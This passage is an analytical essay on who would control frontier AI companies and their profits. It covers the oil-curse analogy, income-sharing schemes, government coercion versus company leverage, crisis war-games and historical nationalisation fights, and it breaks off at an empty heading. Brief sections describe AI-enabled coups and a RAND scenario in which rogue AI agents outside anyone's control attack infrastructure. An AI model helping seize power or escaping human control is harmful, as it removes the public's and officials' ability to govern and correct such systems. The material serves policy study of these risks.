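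*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Some governments depend on oil money and have little financial reason to educate their people or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that depend on AI profits to behave similarly. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

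Oil states differ enormously in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue, much as Acemoglu and Robinson do, that rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work on rulers with AI, because they could spot a revolt early and go back to repression.

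Drago and Laine cite Norway as a country that escaped the resource curse through good government. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that the most democratic ones did not. This evidence is more hopeful for AI than the word "curse" suggests, since the United States was a democracy long before it had AI companies.

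Researchers also dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the effect may exist only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly from natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

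The comparison between oil and AI has other weaknesses. Oil lets a government do without its citizens' taxes. AI could also do their jobs, so its effect could be stronger. But an oil field keeps much of its value when someone finds another, while a better or cheaper model can quickly make an older one worthless. Most oil states also own their oil, so a government that nationalised its AI companies would resemble an oil state more closely than a government that taxed them would.

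### What voters and owners might keep

Governments already support many people whose work earns little or nothing. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that nearly every developed country makes large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. They see no law of nature that would stop these payments after AI and robots take over human work. Taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats, and each pays because the others would punish him if he stopped.

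The example of pensioners is a good reason to doubt that people lose all their bargaining power when they lose their jobs. But pensioners have a powerful ally in today's workers, who expect to grow old themselves. The owners of AI companies have no similar reason to expect to live on a public dividend one day.

Political choices make a large difference to income inequality, even among countries with similar economies. *Crisis without Collapse* compares countries by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for complete inequality. In 2019, the United States and Finland had similar coefficients before taxes and benefits, at 0.505 and 0.512, but after taxes and benefits the United States was at 0.395 and Finland at 0.273. Voters can evidently spread income much more widely if they choose to, but Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution and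 Inequality* that becoming a democracy does not consistently reduce inequality after taxes.

Voters also keep control of the army as long as soldiers obey the law and the elected government. An owner who defied a tax would face police, and if necessary troops, whom he does not employ. His position would improve only if AI systems he controlled did the work of those forces, or if the forces could not operate without his company. Who controls automated weapons and policing may therefore matter more to this dispute than how many office jobs AI replaces.

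Automation could weaken the owners as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI systems make more of the investment decisions that now give owners influence over governments. Owners who no longer made those decisions would contribute only a legal title, and a government could tax them heavily or replace them without losing their skill or effort. This is unlikely to help the public soon, because AI companies still need outside money for data centres, and they still need human researchers, who can leave for another country.

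Competition might also limit the owners' power. If many companies sold equally good models, customers would pay little more than the cost of running them. 80,000 Hours lists strong competition as one reason power might stay widely spread. But competition does not restore lost wages, and it adds to the pressure on companies to replace workers. It could prevent one owner from becoming too powerful and still leave the public with less leverage over owners as a group.

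A share in an AI company is a legal claim that has value only if courts and police enforce it. This limits the protection available to people who hope to buy shares before their wages fall. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the possibility that people become too weak to preserve property rights. Whoever commanded an automated army could cancel small investors' shares as easily as welfare payments.

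Large owners would be vulnerable too, especially to a government that no longer needed their cooperation. Property rights might still survive full automation if owners defended each other's claims for fear of losing their own, much as taxpayers now support punishing cheats. A small shareholder who contributed nothing to that defence would depend on the others to protect his claim as well. Most owners, as well as workers, therefore have a reason to want courts that can bind both the government and the largest companies.

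### Where different schemes leave control

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing the income from AI by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces it. Capital here means the companies, computers and robots that would do most of the work.

| Scheme | Who owns the capital | How citizens could influence its use |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | By appealing to the owners |
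| Universal basic income: the government pays everyone cash | Private owners | By electing a government that taxes and regulates the owners |
| Public wealth fund: the state holds shares and pays out the dividends | The state | By electing a government that also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital: each citizen receives shares or other assets | Citizens | By voting their own shares |
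| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Citizens | By redirecting, shutting down or destroying equipment |

A basic income depends on the government remaining able and willing to tax the owners. A public wealth fund is somewhat safer, because it receives dividends even if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital pays dividends directly to citizens, so a hostile government would have to take their property to stop the payments.

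The ranking is not strict. Trammell and Ho point out that an active public fund with a large block of shares might influence a company more than millions of citizens with a few shares each. The type of share also matters. Non-voting shares would give citizens no say, and ordinary shares in a company like Anthropic would give them very little.

Citizens could also take a cash payment and buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a government might hand out the capital instead. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. One person's ownership of shares may also protect others, since widely spread ownership makes it harder for a few rich people to dominate politics. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, including in private companies that would not deal with small investors.

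Of these schemes, only the kill switch would restore something like the power to strike. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and be able to stop it, as workers can now stop work. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that putting destruction devices in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They include it to show how far control could go. They also warn that the range of politically possible schemes may shrink as AI advances. The owners or the government would have to agree to install the switches, so the public would need to demand them while it still had something else to withhold.

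## Theory and exercises: could the dispute become coercive or a cold war?

In 2026, the state holds most of the effective means of coercion. An American AI company can refuse to serve its government, but the president can cut the company off from chips, banks and customers. The balance would shift toward the company if officials could no longer work without its systems, or if its AI could disable the forces that enforce the law.

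### What each side could do

The table lists the main steps open to an American company and to the American government.

| Who acts | Step | Usable in December 2026? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Withhold a service | Yes | Competitors can replace it |
| Company | Move abroad | Hardly | Federal control over chips, money and technology |
| Company | Make officials dependent on its systems | Partly | Officials can buy from several suppliers |
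| Company | Use superior hacking ability against the state | Could do damage but could not win | Police can arrest executives and close data centres |
| State | Ban a company from contracts | Yes | Lawsuits |
| State | Block exports and freeze assets | Yes | The law requires a foreign connection |
| State | Compel production | Partly | Unclear whether the law covers retraining a model |
| State | Seize the company | Only with Congress's consent | Staff and investors may leave |
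| State | Arrest executives | Yes, if they break the law | Prosecutors need evidence of a crime |

The economics writer Noah Smith recounts in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that the Department of War turned to OpenAI when Anthropic insisted on two limits to the military use of Claude in early 2026. A refusal is harder to get around if the company trains it into the model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard imagines a government that obtains the newest Claude and finds that it declines requests related to automated killing. The government would then have to make the company retrain the model.

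Dependence builds up more slowly. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, by Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, relays Anthropic's account that military and intelligence agencies use Claude extensively and that it was the first major language model on classified government networks. Replacing such a system takes time, so even a company with capable competitors has some leverage over officials.

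A frontier company might also have better hacking tools than its government. It could do serious damage with them today, but the police could still arrest the people who gave the order. To prevent that, the hacking would also have to stop police and soldiers from acting, which would take much stronger AI than any company has now.

The state could take all of its steps with today's AI, though some need clearer law. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the government direct private production for national defence, and the Pentagon threatened to use it on Anthropic. Officials who order steel or face masks can specify exactly what they want, but jhallard doubts that they could do the same for the behaviour of a retrained model. The government can also apply pressure indirectly, for example by delaying a data centre's permits or making visas harder to get for a company's foreign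 researchers.

### Whether a company could leave

Owners have often tried to discourage regulation by threatening to leave a country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the leading American AI companies can no longer make this threat credibly. To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and model weights. Moving only the headquarters would achieve little, because the US government could order American data centres to stop serving the company.

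Two laws give the president most of the power he would need. The Export Administration Regulations cover advanced AI chips, and the president can change the list of controlled items himself. The regulations treat a company as an exporter even when it ships its own chips to its own building abroad. If the president finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. He could use it to stop transfers of money and model weights. Executives who broke either law could go to prison.

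A frontier company would find it nearly impossible to leave secretly. It would need to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of staff, while chip smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time.

The company could instead abandon its American property and start again, but it would struggle to buy new chips. Chipmakers rely on American equipment and software, so Washington could threaten to cut off any chipmaker that supplied the company. Nearly every major bank does business in the United States, so the company would also have trouble paying its staff. It also could not easily rent enough computing elsewhere. Froman puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at roughly 75% and China's at about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

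Redwood Research makes a strong case that a whole company could not suddenly leave the country, but the case depends on the president wanting to stop the move and judges letting him. Judges have already ruled against President Trump's tariffs, though Redwood Research considers that ruling a poor guide because tariffs are taxes and a ban on exports is not. Measures that stop a company from moving probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money. Owners could also stay and stop investing, so blocking their exit would not protect a government from an investment strike.

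A president can stop a company from leaving the country on his own authority, which makes this much easier than nationalising it. Redwood Research points out that a president needs approval from Congress to take private property, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that once permitted such takeovers have lapsed. A president who was abusing his office could use the same powers to stop a company from leaving to escape him.

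### What a seizure would capture

jhallard, who spent a few years in technical work at a frontier lab, argues that an AI lab might not keep running after its owner leaves, as a factory usually can. The leading labs have no fixed recipe for a better model. They depend on a small number of researchers, much of whose knowledge is unwritten. These researchers can move to a competitor, and many are rich enough to quit on principle. Meta hired top researchers from other labs with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 it had still not caught up.

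jhallard then describes an imaginary takeover. The government forces a lab to remove some of its model's refusals. Employees stop working late and begin to document everything in case someone blames them. Three or four senior researchers leave, investors lower their estimate of the company's value, and the company can no longer easily raise the money it has promised to spend on computing. The government guarantees its debts and takes board seats in return. Security clearances divide the staff, customers go elsewhere, and officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

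Nobody has tested this sequence, and a real takeover might do less damage. If the sequence is roughly right, though, owners are in a stronger position than the list of coercive means suggests. In the earlier worked example, the public had a 0.7 chance of winning a prize worth 100 and could expect 55 from a fight after costs of 15. If the company would be worth only 40 after a forced takeover, the public could expect 0.7 × 40 − 15 = 13. To avoid a fight, it would then let the owners keep up to 87, instead of 45.

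This protection depends on what the government wants. A government that wants the profits or the best military AI would lose by wrecking the lab, but one that wants to stop a dangerous system or punish a critic would not need the lab to keep working.

The protection may also be temporary, because the labs are trying to automate their own research. jhallard contrasts a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated work. The government has decades of experience managing the executives of defence contractors, so it might do better to wait until a takeover would no longer drive away people the lab can't replace.

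The commitment problem, by contrast, is a reason for the government to act before the owners grow stronger. Whether waiting helps depends on whether labs can work without their researchers before officials come to depend on the labs.

### Whether a state would tolerate a private rival

Noah Smith thinks a state will eventually have to take control of frontier AI. If a private army could defeat the state, the state could no longer make laws or protect anyone. Governments therefore limit private weapons. An American may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. Many people in the AI industry, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect frontier AI to become as powerful as nuclear weapons. If they are right, Smith argues, any state, democratic or not, will try to seize control of it in some way. He believes the companies can only submit or try to overthrow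 the state.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reached a similar conclusion in passages that Noahpinion quotes. Thompson objected that Amodei, who is unelected, wanted to decide how the military could use Anthropic's models. He accepted that current models do not rival the US military, but wrote that if AI is on course to become that powerful, Anthropic must leave such decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

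Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, agreed that private firms probably should not impose policy limits on the military. He thought the government should have cancelled Anthropic's contract and explained why. Instead it threatened the company with a supply-chain label meant for firms controlled by foreign adversaries. Ball took this as a warning to every investor that the government would ruin any business that refused its terms. In his view, a government that behaves this way no longer respects private property, which he considers a core principle of the American republic.

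Thompson and Ball mostly agree that elected officials should direct the military. They differ over what a government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. A company that declines to sell a product has not created a rival armed force, so the state's monopoly on force does not by itself justify punishing the refusal. The case for intervention is much stronger if the company could use its AI to resist the police.

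Even then, a state might not need to own the company. Governments let private firms build missiles and fighter jets because officials control who receives them. A law that required a licence to train or run the most capable models might give the state enough security. States have also tolerated private armies for long periods when it suited them, as Britain did with the East India Company's army. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the decision in both capitals to depend on how officials perceive the risks and on leaps in AI development.

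A state's monopoly on force also does not protect citizens from the state. Froman asks whether the American people could remain sovereign if their government used the most powerful models without restriction. Thompson's answer relies on elections, since the Department of War reports to an elected president. That answer depends on whether the public could remove a president who controls those models.

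### Taking power and sharing it

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might take power, even in an established democracy, if AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials who can now refuse orders. The group could be a company's leaders, a head of state and his allies, or a mix of the two. The paper suggests protections that include AI systems that will not help anyone seize power illegally, independent audits, and rules that prevent any one person from having sole control of the most capable systems.

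The argument concerns what much stronger AI would make possible, and it is not evidence that any executive or president intends a coup. It does affect what counts as a good settlement, because moving all control of a frontier system from a founder to a president would still leave one person in control, and the danger of a coup would remain.

Owners and officials might also decide that they gain more from working together than from fighting. A company can offer a government better surveillance, weapons and administration in return for contracts, electricity, protection from competitors and a bailout if the company runs out of money. The two could divide these gains between themselves, while the public received little income and lost influence over both.

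Two of the outcomes jhallard sketches move partly in this direction. In one, the government chooses a cooperative lab as its champion and gives it resources that competitors cannot match. In another, several labs compete to be the most convenient partner for whichever administration is in office. Redwood Research notes that the government has already bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Such a stake could give citizens a share of the profits, or it could tie officials to the company's success.

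Elections make such an alliance risky for the owners. A reader of Noahpinion pointed out that if one president can label a company a supply-chain risk because he dislikes it, a Democratic successor could do the same to SpaceX or Palantir, a defence software firm. Companies that lose out to a favoured competitor also have reason to oppose the alliance. These limits would disappear if the allies could prevent a change of government. A quiet partnership between owners and officials may therefore endanger the public more than an open fight, in which each side has a motive to expose the other.

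### How far the cold-war comparison holds

Few of the conditions of the Cold War hold between an American AI company and its own government. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons, even after suffering a first attack. They ruled separate territories, led rival alliances, competed by backing opposite sides in wars such as Angola's, and signed treaties to limit their weapons.

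| Feature of the US-Soviet standoff | Does it hold for a company and its own government in 2026? | What would make it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can badly hurt the other | Partly, through economic damage | Company systems that the state can neither replace nor switch off |
| Separate territory | No | A foreign host with enough chips, power and banks of its own |
| Rival blocs | No, since companies compete for the government's business | Companies that resist together, perhaps with foreign governments behind them |
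| Proxy contests | Yes, in elections, courts and legislatures | Nothing further |
| Arms control | No, since ordinary law can set the limits | A company strong enough to defy the law |

If a frontier AI company collapsed, savers would lose money and cloud providers would lose a customer that had promised to spend vast sums on computing. jhallard expects a government to rescue such a company for this reason, much as governments have rescued large banks. But the threat of economic damage does not protect the executives, because the government could dismiss them and keep the company running.

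The Soviet Union could deter an attack because its missiles would survive long enough for it to retaliate. A company whose staff and machines are inside the United States has no comparable protection, because the police could arrest the people who planned a retaliation and cut the power to the machines they needed. The company could change this only by moving out of reach or by building systems that kept working against the state after the arrests. The exit argument suggests that a company cannot move out of reach for now, since even one with data centres in space would still need chips from American-controlled supplies.

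Arms control would also differ from that of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated treaties because neither could send police to inspect the other's weapons. A legislature can require an AI company to admit inspectors, and a court can enforce the law. If a government had to bargain for permission to enter a data centre in its own territory, the company running it would already have gained some of the independence of a state.

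A long hostile standoff could still develop, with lawsuits, election spending and cancelled contracts on both sides. It would last only as long as officials thought force was not worth the consequences, or as long as judges and voters would not let them use it. Law and politics would restrain the government, the stronger side, whereas in the Cold War each superpower also had to fear the other's weapons.

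The comparison better fits a conflict between an American company and a foreign government. India, for example, cannot close a data centre in Texas, and would struggle to replace American AI services if it suddenly lost them. Froman describes countries other than the United States and China as starting from "profound dependence". Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which has a European board and staff and keeps all its machines in Europe, is a partial remedy. In a serious confrontation, however, an American company would probably ask the US government for protection. The conflict would then be partly between two states, and the US government would gain more power over the company.

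### What crisis exercises add

Since no such standoff has occurred, some researchers have asked people to act one out. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early game for eight players. The roles included the US president and secretary of defense, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet, which owns Google, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Players chose technologies to develop and turned them into products, while a "world chaos" score tracked global instability. The designers wanted to learn, among other things, how relations between states and companies would change as AI created and concentrated more wealth.

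The game grew into Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI developers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experiences of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Facilitators can notice recurring strategies, but their impressions cannot establish how likely a state is to take over a company. Even an exact count of takeovers in the games would be hard to interpret, because the rules determine what a state must give up to take over a company and how the company can respond.

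RAND, an American research organisation, has run many more games in a shorter format. Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task.

In a typical two-hour session, 10 to 16 people play senior US officials who must advise the president during a crisis. A briefer describes the situation, the players discuss what to do, and then the situation changes, usually for the worse. Because nobody plays the AI company, these sessions can show how officials might treat it but not how its owners would react.

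The scenario closest to a dispute over control is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted direct government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data. These responses are closer to a partnership than to a seizure, but the scenario encouraged them by having the company ask for help while China was catching up.

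The players also had to decide whether to believe the company. They wanted the government to be able to check for itself whether a system was AGI and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. In Fearon's terms, the company had private information and a reason to exaggerate. A government without its own experts could pay too much for a weak system, or fail to notice that a company was becoming dangerous.

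RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario exposed a similar weakness. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and players later learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. In a second *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs with 50 participant places. Current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts filled the rest.

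Players noticed that most AI experts work for private companies, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks. They also doubted that officials could selectively shut down dangerous systems without help from the companies running them. The state could have overwhelming legal power over AI companies and still need their cooperation in an emergency.

Players also wanted different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A company that secretly attacked its government might benefit from the same confusion about who was responsible. During the Cold War, each superpower could be fairly sure of identifying who launched a large missile attack, which made the threat of retaliation credible. That threat is weaker when nobody can quickly identify the attacker.

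*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five RAND exercises, concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of very powerful AI in time. It proposes that large customers, investors and insurers demand safety measures before doing business with a developer. This would put pressure on owners without state coercion, although many of those customers and investors also profit from rapid AI development.

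Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful for exploring a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter most. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises. In Two Moonshots, players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a large advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's usual procedures. In a real emergency, officials might decide who controls a frontier system before Congress debated it. The public would then have to win back control from the executive as well as from the owners.

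## History: takeovers and reforms that owners fought without arms

Owners have lost, kept and regained whole industries without armed conflict. Such a case is evidence about AI only if the same mechanism is at work. A bank that withholds credit and an AI company that withholds its models both hurt people who depend on them, so the comparison is fair. How the cases differ also matters, as does whether the differences would help the owners or the public.

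Finally, a case can be well known because of the conflict it caused. Iran and Chile, where disputes over oil and copper ended in coups, are far better known than Britain's purchase of the Bank of England in 1946, when stockholders received government stock that paid them the same income and put up little resistance. The fights over the Second Bank of the United States and British sugar are famous partly because the owners fought so colourfully. British coal and American atomic energy, where owners barely fought, are therefore useful comparisons.

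### The Second Bank of the United States

The Second Bank was a private company with public duties. Congress gave it a 20-year charter in 1816, and the federal government owned a fifth of its shares and deposited its money there. State-chartered banks issued most of the paper money at the time, in the form of notes. The Second Bank collected these notes in the course of business and could demand gold or silver for them. When its president, Nicholas Biddle, wanted other banks to lend less, he presented their notes for payment, and when he wanted them to lend more, he held on to the notes. *The “Monster” of Chestnut Street* (Davies 2008) describes the Bank as by far the largest corporation in the country, with a fifth of all loans.

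President Andrew Jackson thought this was too much power for a private company, and in 1829 he proposed making the Bank an arm of the Treasury. When a Senate committee asked Biddle whether the Bank had ever oppressed the state banks, he said it never had, although it might have destroyed nearly all of them. Hammond (1947), in *Jackson, Biddle, and the Bank of the United States*, defends the Bank's record but considers this a disastrous boast. Jackson referred to Biddle's answer when he vetoed the Bank's new charter.

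The shareholders stood to lose a privilege but not their capital. In his *Bank Veto Message*, Jackson estimated that a new charter would be worth at least $7 million to them. Biddle stood to lose his control over the nation's credit.

Biddle began with persuasion. Campbell's *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War* reports estimates that between early 1830 and July 1832 the Bank spent $50,000 to $100,000 on printing, and lent about $100,000 to newspaper editors and perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 to congressmen. It also paid Senator Daniel Webster, one of its main defenders, as a lawyer. In a letter printed in the *Correspondence of Nicholas Biddle* (ed. Reginald McGrane, 1919), Webster reminds Biddle that his retainer has not been "renewed, or refreshed as usual".

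Biddle applied for a new charter in January 1832, four years early, because his allies expected Jackson to avoid a fight before that autumn's election. Congress passed the bill, and Jackson vetoed it on 10 July. Biddle distributed 30,000 copies of the veto message, apparently expecting it to discredit Jackson. Jackson won the election by 219 electoral votes to 49.

In the autumn of 1833 Jackson began moving the government's deposits, worth $10 million, to state banks. He replaced two Treasury secretaries before he found one who would give the order. The Bank's directors ordered lending cut by $5.8 million in October and by another $3.3 million in January. Between August 1833 and July 1834 its loans fell by $13.2 million, or about 21%. It also made state banks settle their debts in coin, which forced many of them to lend less. Interest on short-term business loans in New York and Boston, which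 had averaged between 5.5% and 7% until mid-1833, reached 24% by the end of January 1834.

It is hard to tell how much of this was an attack. A bank that loses $10 million in deposits has to shrink by about that much, so self-protection could explain up to three-quarters of the cut. Hammond adds that a bank about to lose its charter had to call in loans anyway.

But Biddle's letters also show a political purpose. "Nothing but the evidence of suffering abroad will produce any effect in Congress," he wrote to the head of the Boston branch on 27 January. By "abroad" he meant outside Washington, and he expected "firm restriction" to win the Bank a new charter. According to another letter in the *Correspondence of Nicholas Biddle*, the directors were about to decide on relief for New York at the end of February. They refused it after the governor of Pennsylvania criticised the Bank, a refusal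 that is hard to explain as prudence alone.

Merchants failed and workers lost their jobs, but later research has found that the downturn was milder than people believed at the time. Large amounts of gold and silver were arriving from abroad. Although Biddle ran the country's dominant lender, borrowers had alternatives, because banks in New York City and Massachusetts increased their lending while he reduced his.

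Biddle's allies gave him opposite advice. Samuel Swartwout, New York's customs collector, had begged him in November to lend freely: "Its power has been shown, now let its mercy be manifested." In March the newspaper owner James Watson Webb reported from Washington that the Bank's friends were angry about the relief it granted, because it made their predictions of disaster look false. Easing credit undercut those predictions, but keeping it tight confirmed Jackson's claim that one private company could wreck the economy.

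Delegations of businessmen asked Jackson to give way, and he sent them home. In April 1834 the House of Representatives voted against a new charter and against returning the deposits. The Whigs, the party that supported the Bank, then lost heavily in that year's congressional elections, according to Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States*. The Bank had gone back to normal lending in the summer and was in no danger. Senator Tyler, later president, reported in December 1834 that it held $15.9 million in coin against $16 million in notes.

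Jackson had two advantages that a government facing an AI company would lack or could not count on. The Bank's charter was due to expire in 1836, so he could win by refusing to sign a renewal. AI companies need no such renewal, so a legislature that wants control of them has to act. Jackson also had support from other owners. State banks resented Biddle's restraint on their lending and wanted the government's deposits, and Hammond doubts that Jackson could have destroyed the Bank without them.

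The Bank carried on under a Pennsylvania charter and collapsed in 1841. The government received $7.9 million for shares that had cost it $7 million. Control of credit passed to hundreds of private banks rather than to the public, and no national institution restrained them. The number of banks grew from 329 in 1829 to 788 in 1837. The United States did not have another central bank until the Federal Reserve opened. If a government broke up or bankrupted a leading AI company, the company's power could likewise pass to its competitors.

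The episode also suggests a limit on deliberate investment strikes, which is that voters can blame whoever organizes them, as they could blame Biddle in 1834. The structural power of business usually works through many investors separately losing confidence, which leaves voters with nobody in particular to blame.

### Coal, steel and sugar in Britain

The Labour Party won a majority of nearly 150 seats in the British election of July 1945, on a manifesto that named the industries it intended to buy. Coal was the largest early purchase. Its owners stood to lose their entire business but put up little resistance. Decades of bitter strikes had made them unpopular, and the government had directed production since 1942. In 1945, a committee of mining engineers had also concluded that the industry needed a reorganisation too large for its many separate companies to carry out.

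A tribunal set the price, and about 800 companies received roughly £165 million for their collieries. The National Coal Board took over on 1 January 1947. The Conservatives had opposed the purchase but accepted it in a policy statement later that year. The Board combined the mines into a single organisation, so a later government could not simply return each company's mines. Coal stayed in public ownership until 1994.

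The steel companies had more reason to fight and were better able to. They were profitable, they had fairly good relations with their workers, and a single trade body, the British Iron and Steel Federation, represented them. In 1947 its leader, Andrew Duncan, discussed a compromise with the senior minister Herbert Morrison under which the companies would accept supervision by a public board in exchange for staying in private ownership. The cabinet rejected it, but the argument delayed the nationalisation bill.

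The House of Lords then held out until the government agreed that no company would change hands before the next general election. Labour won that election, in February 1950, with a majority of only five. In February 1951 the state took over some 80 steel companies, paying prices based on their stock-market value. Leading steelmakers refused to join the board of the new public corporation, and the Conservatives promised to undo the purchase. They came to power in October 1951 and passed a law in 1953 to sell the companies.

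The industry was easy to sell because the Labour government had bought the shares but left each company with its own name and managers. Even so, the sales took about ten years, partly because investors feared that Labour would return to power and buy the companies again. Labour did so in 1967, and a Conservative government sold them once more in 1988.

The steel owners had waited for a friendlier government, and they got one in 1951 even though Labour won more votes than the Conservatives. Labour lost because of how the votes were spread across constituencies. If a government took a public stake in AI companies, the next administration could similarly reverse the policy by selling the shares. A merger of several laboratories into one public body would be harder to undo.

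In 1949 Labour named sugar as a candidate for nationalisation, but the proposal never reached parliament. Tate & Lyle, the dominant refiner, had stood to lose its main business. That summer it began printing Mr Cube, a cartoon sugar lump with a sword and shield, on its packets, with slogans such as "Tate not State". Sugar was still rationed, so the packets reached nearly every kitchen in the country, at almost no extra cost to the company. An AI company could go further, because its product can talk to customers and adjust the argument to each of them.

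Labour kept sugar in its 1950 manifesto but introduced no bill, and it left sugar out of the 1951 manifesto. The mascot Mr Cube often gets the credit for keeping sugar private, perhaps too much. Cement was also in the 1950 manifesto, and it stayed private without a comparable mascot. With a majority of five, Labour would have struggled to nationalise either industry.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

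The Swedish plan was meant to transfer ownership of companies gradually. It grew out of a problem created by the unions' own wage policy. LO, the main union confederation, bargained for equal pay for equal work, regardless of what each employer could afford. The most profitable companies therefore paid lower wages than they might have, and their shareholders kept the difference.

LO asked the economist Rudolf Meidner for a remedy. He and two colleagues published a plan in 1975, and LO's congress endorsed it in 1976. Under the plan, each large company would turn 20% of its yearly profit into new shares and give them to union-controlled funds. The money would stay in the company. Existing owners would keep their shares, but their percentage of the company would shrink over time.

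Suppose a company is worth 100 million kronor and makes a profit of 10 million a year. It issues new shares worth 2 million, so after one year the fund owns 2/102 of the company, or just under 2%. If r is the yearly profit as a fraction of the company's value, and r stays the same, the old owners' part after t years is

1 / (1 + 0.2r)^t

The fund owns half the company when (1 + 0.2r)^t = 2, which gives t = ln 2 / ln(1 + 0.2r).

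| Yearly profit as a share of the company's value | Fund owns 20% after about | Fund owns half after about |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 years | 70 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 35 years |
| 20% | 6 years | 18 years |

A 20% stake can bring considerable influence if many small shareholders own the rest and no founder has special voting rights, so control might begin to shift to the fund long before it had a majority.

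Under the same formula, this scheme would also work badly for AI companies. A company that makes a loss, as OpenAI expected to do in 2026, would issue no shares. Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026, doubled to cover a full year, is less than 1% of its stock-market value. Even at a profit rate of 1%, a fund would need about 347 years to acquire half the company. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed employee funds for the United States in his 2020 presidential campaign, but his plan for AI would need a faster method to give the public much of a vote.

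Swedish employers treated the plan as a threat to private ownership. They paid for advertising, organised meetings and warned that investment would leave the country. The campaign lasted for years and strained the cooperation between employers and unions that Swedish wage bargaining had depended on. Small-business owners joined the campaign, although many of their companies were too small for the plan to cover.

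The Social Democrats, the unions' allies, lost the 1976 election after four decades in power. The funds and a dispute over nuclear power both hurt them. They had already retreated from Meidner's version of the funds when they returned to government in 1982 with 45.6% of the vote.

On 4 October 1983, the day parliament opened, about 75,000 people marched through Stockholm against the wage-earner funds. Parliament passed the law creating the funds that December. During the debate, a press photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about the funds, which his own government had proposed.

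The 1983 law created five regional funds that bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on profits and a small payroll levy. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, so the five together could hold at most 40%. Owners now received a market price for any shares they sold, and the unions could no longer expect a majority, so the employers had won their main point before anyone marched in protest.

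Swedish business owners still wanted the wage-earner funds abolished. The Social Democrats won the elections of 1985 and 1988 while the funds existed, so voters evidently did not dislike them enough to change the government. A centre-right coalition took office in October 1991 and abolished them, and much of the money, some 20 billion kronor, went to research foundations. The Social Democrats never brought the funds back. Most voters had been opposed or indifferent throughout, and few people outside the unions felt they had lost anything.

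### Atomic energy in the United States

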